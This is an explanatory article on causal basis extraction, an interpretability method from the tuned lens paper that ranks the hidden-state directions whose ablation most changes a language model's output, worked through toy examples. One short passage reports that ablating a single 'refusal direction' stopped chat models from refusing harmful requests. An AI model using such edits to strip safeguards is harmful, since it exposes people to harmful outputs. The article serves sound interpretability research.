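# Causal basis extraction: finding the directions inside a neural network that influence its output

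## What does it mean for a network to use a feature?

Causal basis extraction is an algorithm that searches a neural network's internal states for the directions whose removal changes the output most. It returns these directions ranked, each at right angles to all the others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced it together with the tuned lens, a learned map that turns a language model's intermediate state into a prediction of its final output. Both tools belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it.

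The algorithm addresses an old difficulty in that field. A trained network holds a great deal of information, and some of it has no effect on the network's output. Finding a piece of information inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network's behaviour depends on it.

### From hidden state to output

Most research on this difficulty concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer for one position in the text is a *hidden state*. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports experiments on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model whose hidden states have 768 numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon,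 a 32-layer model whose hidden states have 4,096.

A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here F represents the computation done by the layer's two parts, an attention block that brings in information from earlier positions and a feed-forward block that transforms the information at one position. The running total is called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so the final hidden state can be written as a sum of everything the layers have contributed, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains.

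The network multiplies that final state by a matrix to get one score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and after "The Eiffel Tower is in" the logits were 0.69 for "Paris" and 0 for both "Rome" and "London". The exponentials are about 2, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are about 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

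Now suppose somebody tampers with a hidden state halfway up the stack, and the probabilities come out as 1/4 for "Paris", 1/2 for "Rome" and 1/4 for "London". How large a change is that? A common yardstick is the *KL divergence*,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

where P is the original distribution and Q the altered one. "Paris" contributes 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 0.5, "Rome" contributes 1/4 × log₂ 1/2 = −0.25, and "London" contributes nothing. The divergence is 0.25 bits, or about 0.17 nats if one takes natural logarithms instead. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, since exchanging P and Q generally gives a different number. Its advantage over counting right answers is that it registers any shift in probability, even one too small to change the top word.

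### Features as directions

A *feature* is a variable that the network represents, such as whether the text is in French or how many brackets are still open. Most researchers assume that a feature lies along some *direction*, a vector **v** of length one that may point anywhere in the space of hidden states, rather than having one of the 768 numbers to itself. They assume this because little in the arithmetic of the residual stream favours the coordinate axes. If you rotate the stream and rotate the matrices that read from it to match, the output stays essentially the same. The amount of the feature in a hidden state **h** is the component ⟨**h**, **v**⟩, a single number found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

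There is decent evidence for the assumption. Ferrando and colleagues cite a classic example from 2013, in which the vector for "Madrid" minus the vector for "Spain" plus the vector for "France" is close to the vector for "Paris". They also describe a 2024 experiment on chat models in which researchers took the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions. Removing that one direction from the output of every component stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

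Still, Belrose and colleagues openly adopt this assumption as a simplification. A variable encoded as a position around a circle would need two directions. And if a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as many researchers suspect, the features cannot all be perpendicular, so a method that returns perpendicular directions cannot match all of them.

### Encoded and used

Encoding a property is easy to confuse with using it. A hidden state *encodes* a property if one can predict the property from the hidden state. The network *uses* that part of the hidden state if changing it would change the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and notes that neuroscientists had to make it first. An experimenter can decode the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the human visual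 system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

Different tools bear on the two claims. A *probe* is a small model, often just a linear classifier, that a researcher trains to predict a property from hidden states. *Ablation* removes the information in a component or along a direction, and the researcher then observes the output. One common version, *mean ablation*, replaces a value with its average over a dataset; along a direction **v** it turns **h** into

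**h** − (⟨**h**, **v**⟩ − m) **v**

where m is the average component. *Patching* puts in a value from another input instead. One runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores part of a hidden state, runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored part in place, and checks whether "Rome" has given way to "Paris".

A network with two coordinates can show how the claims differ. The first coordinate, *a*, is +1 for a favourable film review and −1 for an unfavourable one, each half of the time. The second is a noisy copy, *b* = *a* + *ε*, where *ε* is normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The output depends only on the first coordinate. The word "good" gets the logit *a* and the word "bad" gets −*a*, so a favourable review yields "good" with probability 0.88.

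A probe that sees only *b* and guesses "favourable" whenever *b* is positive is right about 97.7% of the time, because it goes wrong only when the noise is more than two standard deviations out in the wrong direction. So the second coordinate does encode the verdict of the review. But ablating *b*, by replacing it with its average of 0 for every review, leaves the output unchanged and the KL divergence at exactly zero, because the output layer gives *b* no weight. Ablating *a* in the same way gives both words a probability of 1/2 whatever the review, a divergence of 0.47 bits each time. The probe succeeded on *b* because a probe has its own weights, which can pick up a signal that none of the network's weights use.

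*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a similar example without noise. A toy network takes a number *x*, forms the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*) and multiplies it by the output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is again *x*. The first coordinate copies the input exactly but has no effect on the output, which comes entirely from the third. The second coordinate is 0 on every input, so a probe finds nothing in it and mean ablation replaces 0 with 0, but setting it to 1 raises the output by 2. Whether changing a coordinate "would change the output" therefore depends on the new value.

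Trained networks can also encode a feature without using it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on which bracket opened last. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could estimate the nesting depth fairly well (a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth), but ablating the depth directions did not reduce the network's accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link.

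The network may still use depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the quantities from which the attention block computes its links, the depth and distance directions played a part. More generally, *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that ablating one probe direction may leave enough information for a newly fitted probe to recover the property, so an unchanged output does not prove that the network doesn't use the property.

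These models are tiny, but the gap also appears in larger ones. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 often encodes a hierarchical relation along directions that can be read easily but only weakly affect the words it predicts. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) finds that the attention heads that best encode a time horizon are almost entirely different from the heads that causally use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in vision transformers that count objects. Patching certain middle-layer states flips the predicted count, although probes recover little about the count from those states.

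A network can also use a feature to a greater or lesser degree. Munigety gave GPT-2 short unfinished sentences in which two named people go somewhere and one hands the other an object, so that the next word should be the recipient's name, and looked for directions that respond to a particular name. Ablating one such direction lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits, but when fifteen were ablated together, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of the prompts. The network therefore uses these directions if we measure how far its scores move, but hardly at all if we count correct answers.

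### What "causal" means here

In this literature, an intervention is an edit to a computation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained network as a deterministic causal model: a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the others. An experimenter intervenes on a variable by replacing its function with a constant and recomputing everything downstream. The variable may be a single number in a hidden state or, after a change of coordinates, the component along a direction. The causal effect is the resulting change in the output. An experimenter can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, as Geiger and colleagues stress, whereas nobody can intervene so cleanly on an economy or a brain.

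The word "causal" is justified here, but it refers only to the effect of a stated intervention inside one network with fixed weights, on a stated set of inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case of a model that refuses some requests. If hidden states at one layer predict its refusals, that is only an association, since something in an earlier layer could be causing both. If a researcher edits those hidden states and the rate of refusal changes, the edit has an effect under the conditions tested. This does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the same edit will work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's refusals).

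Showing that a network uses a feature doesn't establish what causes what in the outside world. Suppose removing a direction from a model of hospital notes stops the model from predicting pneumonia. The experiment shows that the prediction depends on that direction, but not what gives people pneumonia, since the direction might track the name of the ward. Hu and colleagues argue more generally that a mechanism inside a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the model's subject matter, because the model may compute its answers quite differently from the process that produced its data.

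### Which directions to test

Ablation measures the effect of a direction the researcher has already chosen, but it does not find directions to test. A researcher could ablate the 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 small hidden state one by one, but Makelov and colleagues point out that the subspaces in which features may lie cannot be listed the way neurons can. The hidden state space contains infinitely many directions. Even if we counted only those whose 768 entries all have the same size and differ only in sign, there would be 2⁷⁶⁷ of them, more than 10²³⁰.

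Testing only the obvious candidates can mislead as well. In the film review example, ablating along the diagonal, halfway between the two axes, leaves a hidden state of (−*ε*/2, *ε*/2). This is pure noise, and the output now depends on it alone. The average divergence is about 0.52 bits, slightly more than the 0.47 bits from ablating the coordinate that the output depends on. Testing only the two axes would miss this direction. Someone who tested only the diagonal might conclude that the network uses both coordinates.

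A researcher can label examples for a property, train a probe on them and ablate the direction the probe finds, but this only works for properties that somebody thought to label. Belrose and colleagues started from a related technique, amnesic probing, which they describe as a search for the direction whose erasure most reduces a model's accuracy. This gave them one direction and they wanted many, so they chose each further direction by solving a separate optimisation problem.

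## How does causal basis extraction work?

Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction to test their tuned lens, which predicts a language model's final output from an intermediate hidden state. A lens can predict well but use different information than the model does. If two signals in a hidden state rise and fall together, the lens may use one while the model's later layers use the other. Belrose and colleagues therefore required that if removing a direction from the hidden state greatly changes the lens's output, removing it should also greatly change the model's output. To check this, they first needed a list of the directions that most influence the lens, which causal basis extraction provides.

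### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The tuned lens is a repair of an older tool, the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. The idea depends on the way a transformer adds up its updates. If **h**ₗ is the hidden state that enters layer *l*, the model's logits are

logits = U · LayerNorm(**h**ₗ + Fₗ(**h**ₗ) + Fₗ₊₁(**h**ₗ₊₁) + … )

with the sum running to the last layer. U is the *unembedding matrix*, which turns the final hidden state into one score per token. LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step: it subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. The logit lens simply leaves out the later updates:

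LogitLens(**h**ₗ) = U · LayerNorm(**h**ₗ)

The result is the prediction that the model would make if every remaining layer added nothing.

This can work because layers mostly refine what is already there. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia 6.9B, one of a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, by skipping each of its 32 layers in turn. Only skipping the first layer seriously harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, the logit lens's predictions approach the model's final prediction more or less steadily from layer to layer.

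The logit lens works badly on other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top guess at more than half the layers is often the token the model has just read, rather than a plausible next token. It is also biased, because it gives some tokens systematically more probability than the model does when averaged over a dataset. The KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the lens's is around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the same measure between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits.

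Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. The updates of the later layers need not average out to zero, so the model may depend on their average as a constant offset, which the logit lens throws away. The other reason is drift, since different layers may represent the same feature along different directions. In Pythia 12B, for example, two dimensions with very large variance appear at the fourth layer and dominate the statistics of the hidden states from then on. The tuned lens has a correction for each problem, a vector **b**ₗ for the missing offset and a matrix Aₗ for the drift:

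TunedLensₗ(**h**ₗ) = U · LayerNorm(Aₗ**h**ₗ + **b**ₗ)

The pair (Aₗ, **b**ₗ) is called a *translator*, and each layer has its own. Training freezes the model and adjusts only the translator to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's. Every translator starts as the identity (Aₗ leaves the vector unchanged and **b**ₗ is zero or close to it), so the tuned lens starts as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each.

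The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own output, even when that output is wrong, rather than the word that actually comes next in the text. A probe trained on true answers becomes more accurate by using information that the model contains but doesn't use. Information unrelated to the model's output doesn't help the tuned lens, but information that is only correlated with whatever determines the output still can, which is why the causal test was needed.

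Translators take fairly little compute to train. Belrose and colleagues tested causal basis extraction on Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, so each matrix Aₗ has about a million entries. A new unembedding matrix for each layer would instead have about 51 million entries, and they found that this approach needed more training and often gave worse predictions. A full set of translators trains in under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. The resulting lens is far less biased than the logit lens and predicts the next token better in every family of models they tried. A translator trained for one layer also usually works at neighbouring layers with a modest loss, so the drift between layers must be gradual.

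### The algorithm

Causal basis extraction takes a function f that turns hidden states into logits, and a sample of hidden states to apply it to. For now, f is the tuned lens at one layer.

It also needs a way of erasing whatever a hidden state holds along a direction **v**. Belrose and colleagues use mean ablation, which they write as

**x**′ = **x** + P(**x̄** − **x**)

Here **x** is the hidden state, **x̄** is the average hidden state over the dataset, and P is the matrix that projects vectors onto **v** (if **v** is a unit vector, P = **vv**ᵀ). This is the earlier ablation formula in matrix form.

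Earlier work often set the component to zero, which can make a direction seem to carry vital information about the input when it carries almost none. Suppose a component lies between 49 and 51 on every input, and the later computation uses it as a constant. Setting it to zero would shift the hidden state by about 50, far outside its usual range, and the output might degrade badly. Replacing the component with its mean of 50 would shift the state by at most 1.

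Replacing a value with its mean can also do more damage than necessary. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, looked for the constant that harms a model's predictions least. They worked with GPT-2 small, on prompts where the next word should be one of two names, and ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. For the median component, the least harmful constant did a third as much damage as the mean. They attribute the other two-thirds of the mean's damage to what they call spoofing, in which the replacement value, combined with other values that still reflect the real input, gives later layers misleading information. Causal basis extraction is vulnerable to spoofing because it looks for the direction whose ablation does the most damage, whether the damage comes from lost information or misleading information. Using the least harmful constant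 would avoid some of this damage, but each candidate direction has its own best constant, so the search for directions would need a second optimisation inside it.

The *influence* of a unit vector **v** is the average KL divergence between the output before the ablation and the output after it:

σ(**v**; f) = E[ D( f(**h**) ‖ f(**h**′) ) ]

where **h**′ is **h** with **v** ablated, the average runs over the sample of hidden states, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities before the comparison.

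The rest is repeated search. The algorithm looks for the unit vector with the greatest influence. It then looks for the most influential unit vector at right angles to that one, then for the most influential at right angles to both, and so on until it has as many as the user wants or the space has no directions left. At the end it sorts them by influence. In pseudocode:

```
input:  f, a map from hidden states to logits
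        H, a sample of hidden states with mean m
        k, how many directions to find (at most the dimension d)

influence(v):
    for each h in H:
        h' = h + <m - h, v> v
        divergence = KL( softmax f(h) || softmax f(h') )
    return the average divergence

basis = empty list
repeat k times:
    find the unit vector v with the greatest influence(v)
        among those orthogonal to every vector in basis
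    add v to basis
sort basis by influence, largest first
```

The algorithm tests every candidate direction on the intact hidden state. When it searches for the fifth direction, the first four are still in place and only limit which directions it can consider. The fifth influence therefore measures how much the output changes when only that direction is removed, rather than the additional change from removing it after the first four.

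In the film-review network from the earlier example, the output depends only on the first coordinate, and the second is a noisy copy of the first. With two coordinates, a direction is an angle, measured here from the first axis towards the second. Ablation gave 0.47 bits at 0° (the first axis) and none at 90° (the second). The most influential direction is at about 24°, with an influence of 0.75 bits.

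The tilted direction has more influence than the first axis because the two coordinates rise and fall together. On a favourable review, the component along the tilted direction averages about 1.32, since both coordinates contribute to it. Subtracting that component lowers the first coordinate by about 1.21, from 1 to −0.21. The network's output now leans slightly towards "bad" for favourable reviews and towards "good" for unfavourable ones, which is further from the original output than an output that favoured neither word would be. The only direction at right angles to the tilted direction is at 114°, and its influence is 0.02 bits.

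So the algorithm returns two directions and assigns nearly all the influence to the first, which fairly describes a network whose output depends on a single number. But the first direction is tilted 24° away from the coordinate that the output depends on, towards one that doesn't affect the output.

### Its debt to principal component analysis

Causal basis extraction finds directions one at a time, an approach Belrose and colleagues borrowed from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising data with many dimensions. PCA finds the direction along which the data points vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. Causal basis extraction follows broadly the same procedure, but looks for the directions with the most influence on the network's output.

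The replacement changes which directions the method can find. PCA uses only the hidden states, so it would rank the two outlier dimensions of Pythia 12B highest regardless of their effect on the output. In the film-review network, PCA's first direction lies about 49° from the first axis, slightly closer to the second, because the noise makes the useless coordinate vary more than the other.

Causal basis extraction lacks some of PCA's conveniences. Variance is a simple quadratic function of the direction, so finding the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix gives all the principal components at once, exactly and in order. Their variances also add up to the total variance of the data, which is why people commonly read the "variance explained" by a component as a share of the whole. Influences can't be read this way because they don't add up to anything in particular. In the film-review network,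 the two influences sum to 0.77 bits, but ablating both directions together, which wipes out the hidden state, gives only 0.47 bits, less than ablating the first alone.

The test for each direction comes from amnesic probing, but it measures KL divergence instead of lost accuracy. Calculating KL divergence doesn't require correct answers, so causal basis extraction can run on unlabelled text.

### Running the search

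No formula gives the direction of greatest influence, so it has to be found numerically. Belrose and colleagues computed influence using one batch of 131,072 tokens drawn at random from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They kept this batch in memory throughout. For Pythia 410M, the batch's hidden states at one layer take up about half a gigabyte.

The search uses L-BFGS, a common optimiser. Like simpler methods, L-BFGS follows the slope of the function, but it also compares the slopes at its last several steps to estimate how the function curves, which lets it take longer and better-aimed steps. A *strong Wolfe line search* sets the length of each step. It accepts a step only if the function has improved enough for the distance covered and the slope in that direction has levelled off enough. Keeping the batch fixed makes the curvature estimate more accurate, because if the sample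 changed between steps, part of the difference between two slopes would come from the new data.

Belrose and colleagues started each search from a singular vector of the lens. Singular vectors are perpendicular input directions, ranked by how strongly a matrix stretches them. A direction that the lens's matrices stretch a lot has a good chance of strongly affecting the lens's output, and the search converged faster from these vectors than from random directions.

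If the optimiser always found the true maximum, the influences would come out in descending order, because each search covers only part of the space covered by the one before. In practice, Belrose and colleagues saw some influences larger than earlier ones. This happens because the problem is not convex. It can have several local maxima, and an optimiser that follows the gradient can stop at one that is not the highest.

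Even the film-review network has a second peak, at about 119°, where the influence is only 0.02 bits. A search that starts anywhere between 90° and roughly 130° will climb to it and stop. The second search then has only one direction left, at 29°, and finds an influence of 0.74 bits. The final sort puts the two in the right order, but the axes stay at 29° and 119° instead of 24° and 114°. This error is small, but in a space of 1,024 dimensions a poor early choice restricts every later search, and nobody can tell from the sorted list whether its first entry is the most influential direction in the space or only the best one the optimiser found. Running the search again from other starting points and comparing the results would be a sensible precaution.

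### Cost

Belrose and colleagues describe the algorithm as computationally intensive, because a full run at one layer has to find one vector for each dimension of the hidden state, in sequence. For Pythia 410M, that is 1,024 vectors at each of 24 layers, or 24,576 in total. The last vector at each layer requires no search, because only one direction remains. The 32-layer Gaperon has 4,096 dimensions, so it would need more than 130,000 vectors.

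Finding each direction takes a search of many steps, and every step recomputes the output for the whole batch. With the tuned lens on Pythia 410M, computing the influence once takes roughly seven trillion multiplications, nearly all of them in the unembedding matrix, and computing its slope takes about 14 trillion more. Different layers can be searched at the same time on different machines, but the searches within a layer must run in order because each depends on the results of the earlier ones.

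Stopping the search early saves computation. The definition allows any number of directions up to the full dimension, and in another experiment Belrose and colleagues used only the ten most influential at each layer. But influence doesn't reliably decrease from one search to the next, so someone who stops after ten searches may miss a direction more influential than some of those already found.

Another proposal for reducing the computation is to optimise a multidimensional subspace at each step instead of a single direction. The ablation formula already allows this if P projects onto the subspace. With 16-dimensional subspaces, Pythia 410M would need 64 searches per layer and 1,536 in total, though each search would have many more unknowns. This approach would suit a variable that the network encodes as a position around a circle, because it could remove both directions involved at once.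 However, the ranking would be coarser, because ablating a subspace has the same effect whichever perpendicular axes describe it. The search would show that a 16-dimensional block matters without identifying any direction within it.

### On the lens or on the model

The function f can be any function that turns hidden states into logits, not only a lens. For example, it can be the rest of the model, meaning all the layers above the chosen one. The search would then return the directions whose ablation most changes the model's actual output, which is what most users of the method will want to know. Belrose and colleagues thought their approach would probably also work for networks other than language models.

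In the rest of the model, attention carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so ablating a direction at one word can change the predictions at every word after it. Researchers therefore have to choose where to ablate. Belrose and colleagues removed directions at all positions at once and averaged the divergence over positions.

Searching on the lens avoids this complication and takes less compute, because the search doesn't have to run the model again once the hidden states are in memory. At one multiplication per weight, the lens on Pythia 410M needs about 53 million multiplications for each hidden state. Running the rest of the model takes about 340 million from just after the first layer, roughly six times as many, and about 130 million from layer 18, a little more than twice as many. The ratio grows with the size of the model, because the unembedding matrix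 becomes a smaller share of the weights. For Pythia 12B, it would be around 40 near the first layer.

The drawback is that the method finds the directions that matter to the lens, which is only indirect evidence about the model. The lens is trained separately and has about a million weights of its own at every layer. Where it predicts poorly, the directions that most affect its output may be poor guides to the model too. This wasn't a problem for Belrose and colleagues, because they were testing the lens, and they then ablated the directions in the model to see whether they mattered there as well.

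Searching on the lens can also miss directions that mainly affect later tokens, because the lens uses the hidden state at one position only to predict the next token. In the sentence "The Eiffel Tower, which my aunt visited last spring, is in Paris", the model may well store information about the city at the word "Tower" and retrieve it through attention when it predicts "Paris". The token right after "Tower", however, is a comma. A direction that holds the city could therefore have almost no influence on the lens at that position but a large influence on what the model eventually writes. A search on the rest of the model could find this direction, whereas a search on the lens would rank it low or rank it for some other effect it happens to have.

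Anyone who wants to try either version will probably have to write the search themselves. FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, the code library that accompanies the paper, has tools for training and evaluating lenses. Its documentation lists modules for the lenses, the unembedding step, plotting and loading lenses that others have trained, but none for causal basis extraction. The library has not changed much lately. In June 2026 its package page still showed version 0.2.0, which piwheels' *tuned-lens* (2023) dates to 18 July 2023, with a warning that the software had not reached version 1.0. The library does include a ready-made f for many common models, and the search is short enough to write on top of that.

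## What does the influence score measure?

Influence is an average KL divergence, but we can't tell from that definition alone what makes it large. In the film-review network, the highest-scoring direction the search found was tilted 24° away from the coordinate that determines the output. An approximate formula for influence, which holds when an ablation changes the output only slightly, shows what causes such tilts and when to expect them.

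### A formula for small changes

The calculation is not in the form Belrose and colleagues use, but it starts from their definition of influence and takes three steps.

Let c = ⟨**v**, **h** − **m**⟩ be the component of the hidden state along **v**, measured from the average hidden state **m**. Mean ablation moves the hidden state by −c**v**.

Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each entry of **h**. The ablation changes the logits by about −cJ**v**.

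Finally, a small change Δ**z** in the logits produces a divergence, in nats, of about

D ≈ ½ Δ**z**ᵀ G Δ**z**,  with G = diag(**p**) − **pp**ᵀ

where **p** is the vector of original probabilities. The expression Δ**z**ᵀGΔ**z** is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A variance is the right quantity here because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities alone. In the earlier example "Paris" had probability 1/2 and "Rome" and "London" 1/4 each. Raising the logit of "Rome" by 0.2 gives a variance of 0.04 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.0075, so the formula predicts a divergence of 0.00375 nats. The exact value is 0.00387.

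The divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero and the expansion has no first-order term. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) proves that the zero slope also cancels every term involving the network's own curvature, so JᵀGJ is exactly the second derivative of the divergence at the starting point.

Putting the three steps together gives

σ(**v**) ≈ ½ E[ c² · **v**ᵀJᵀGJ**v** ]

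Causal basis extraction defines the influence of a direction **v** as half the average product of two quantities. The first is the squared distance of the hidden state from its mean along **v**, which averages to the variance along **v**. The second is how strongly the output responds to a small push along **v**. PCA ranks directions by variance alone. The singular vectors of the Jacobian rank them by response alone (without the weighting by G), and several newer methods build on the Jacobian in this way.

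Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested the response factor on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. They added α**v** to a hidden state, where **v** is a random unit vector, and predicted a divergence of (α²/2) · **v**ᵀJᵀGJ**v**. Across 64 directions and 14 values of α from 0.3 to 128, the predictions closely followed the observed divergences. Ablation is the same edit with α = −c, so its size depends on the input.

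They also found that the output responds to few directions at a time. By a measure of how many directions share the response, the median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or roughly 1% of the dimensions. It was lowest in early layers (8 to 13 directions) and rose with depth. The output responds to different directions in different text, so a direction can matter a lot in one sentence and hardly at all in another.

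The influence score averages over such differences, so a direction that shifts the output by 1 nat on 1% of tokens and does nothing elsewhere scores the same as one that shifts it by 0.01 nats everywhere. A direction along which the sample never varies scores zero, even if the network would respond strongly to changes along it. For example, if every text in the sample is English, ablating the direction that separates English from French replaces each component with nearly the same value, so the direction scores close to zero.

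How badly does the formula do when changes are not small? In the film-review network the log-odds of "good" over "bad" are +2 or −2, and ablating the coordinate that matters takes them to zero. The formula gives 0.30 bits for this, against a true value of 0.47. It uses G at the starting point, where one word has probability 0.88 and the output is fairly insensitive, but the output becomes more sensitive as the odds approach even. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives the exact version,

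D = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Δ**z**ᵀ G(**p**(t)) Δ**z** dt

where **p**(t) is the distribution after a fraction t of the logit change. Holding G at its starting value recovers the factor of one half. Even the exact integral takes the change in logits as given, and in a deep network that change is only roughly proportional to the push.

In the film-review network, the formula still puts the most influential direction within a degree of the 24° that the exact calculation gives, but it understates the influence there by about 40%. So, at least in this case, it is more reliable for identifying the most influential directions than for estimating their scores.

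### One variable, two influential directions

In the film-review network, the winning direction tilted because its two coordinates were correlated. Independent coordinates can also produce a tilt if their variances differ.

Take a hidden state with two independent coordinates, *x* with variance 9 and *y* with variance 1, both averaging zero. The output is "yes" or "no", and the log-odds of "yes" are 0.2*y*. The coordinate *x* has no effect on the output. Because the odds stay near even, G reduces to 1/4, and the output's response to a unit vector **v** = (*v*₁, *v*₂) is 0.2² × *v*₂² / 4 = 0.01*v*₂². The variance along **v** is 9*v*₁² + *v*₂². Half the product of the two is the influence:

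| Direction | Variance along it | Response | Influence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the *x* axis | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), the *y* axis | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| (0.66, 0.75) | 4.5 | 0.0056 | 0.0127 |
| (−0.75, 0.66) | 5.5 | 0.0044 | 0.0120 |

PCA would choose the *x* axis and the Jacobian would choose the *y* axis. Causal basis extraction first chooses (0.66, 0.75), which has the highest influence of any direction in the plane. The only direction orthogonal to it is (−0.75, 0.66), which scores almost as high. The algorithm therefore returns two directions of nearly equal influence, each scoring more than twice as high as the *y* axis, even though the network's output depends only on *y*.

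Ablating the direction (0.66, 0.75) adds variation from *x*, which the network ignores, to *y*, which the network uses. For example, at the hidden state (3, 0), the log-odds are zero and the network gives "yes" a probability of 50%. Since *y* is already at its mean, there is no information in it to remove. But the hidden state has a component of 1.98 along (0.66, 0.75), and subtracting it leaves about (1.69, −1.49), which lowers the probability of "yes" to 43%. Over all inputs, about 92% of the variance in *y* after this ablation comes from *x*.

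Li and Janson called this effect spoofing, and here it accounts for most of the score. Makelov and colleagues describe a related illusion that arises when researchers patch along a direction instead of ablating it. Spoofing also explains why influences aren't additive. The two directions' influences sum to 0.0247 nats, but removing both directions, which wipes out the hidden state, has an effect of only 0.005 nats.

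Let *s* be the variance of the ignored coordinate divided by the variance of the one that matters. The search finds the correct axis as long as *s* is no more than 2. Above 2, the highest-scoring direction tilts away from that axis, approaching 45° as *s* grows. When *s* is large, both reported directions score about *s*/4 times as much as the correct axis, so with a ratio of 100, each would look about 25 times as influential as the coordinate that matters.

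Large ratios do occur in trained models, as the two outlier dimensions of Pythia 12B show. The toy calculation doesn't apply to them exactly, because changing a very large coordinate makes LayerNorm rescale all the others, so every coordinate has some effect. But LayerNorm doesn't prevent an ablation from moving variation from a coordinate with little effect to one with a large effect.

A search restricted to the coordinate axes would avoid the tilt in this example, but it couldn't find a feature that lies between the axes. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) scored single coordinates much as Belrose and colleagues later scored directions. They set one coordinate to zero at a time in the last four layers of models such as GPT-2 and BERT, and averaged the resulting KL divergence over 10,000 predictions. To test whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity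 also matter to the model's behaviour, they compared this average with each coordinate's share of cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are.

### Giving every direction the same variance

Dividing *x* by 3 fixes the example, because both coordinates then have variance 1. The variance along every unit vector is also 1, so the influence varies with direction only through the response, and equals 0.005*v*₂². The same search now picks the *y* axis, with 0.005 nats, and the direction perpendicular to it scores zero. Changing the units of one coordinate has changed the answer, although the network computes the same function as before.

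Correlated coordinates need a fuller version of this step called *whitening*, a change of coordinates that gives the data the same variance in every direction and leaves no two coordinates correlated. Whitening also fixes the film-review example. The highest-scoring direction then measures only the verdict *a*, and removing it changes the hidden state from (*a*, *a* + *ε*) to (0, *ε*). The noise is unchanged, the output goes to even odds, and the influence is again 0.47 bits. The other direction scores zero.

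Whitening also makes the search easier. In the original coordinates, influence is the product of two quantities that depend on **v**, the variance and the response, and it can have several peaks. Whitening makes the variance equal in every direction, so only the response affects the comparison. If the response is also roughly the same across inputs, finding the directions becomes an eigenvector problem, as in PCA, and all the solutions can be found at once. In the small-change approximation, their influences then add up to the effect of ablating everything. Shafran and Geva found that the response varies with context, so this holds only roughly for real models.

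*LEACE* (2023), developed at EleutherAI and three other institutions, uses the same idea for a different task. It erases a labelled concept from hidden states so that no linear probe can recover it, while changing the states as little as possible. It whitens the data, projects out the directions that correlate with the concept, and then undoes the whitening. In the original coordinates, the result is usually an *oblique* projection, which measures along one direction and subtracts along another.

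An example from the same paper shows why this removes less. Let *x*₁ and a label *Z* each be +1 or −1, independently, and let *x*₂ = *x*₁ + *Z*. Setting *x*₂ to zero erases the label, but it also removes the copy of *x*₁, which is unrelated to the label, and the mean squared change is 2. Replacing *x*₂ with *x*₁ also erases the label completely, but the mean squared change is only 1.

The difference matters in language models too. Using LEACE to erase information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method that projects at right angles raised it to 3.24, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The researchers concluded that the older method alone would have led them to overestimate how much the model depends on parts of speech. The older method also handles the mean differently, so the angle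 of projection may not explain the whole gap, but the error is in the direction the two-coordinate example predicts.

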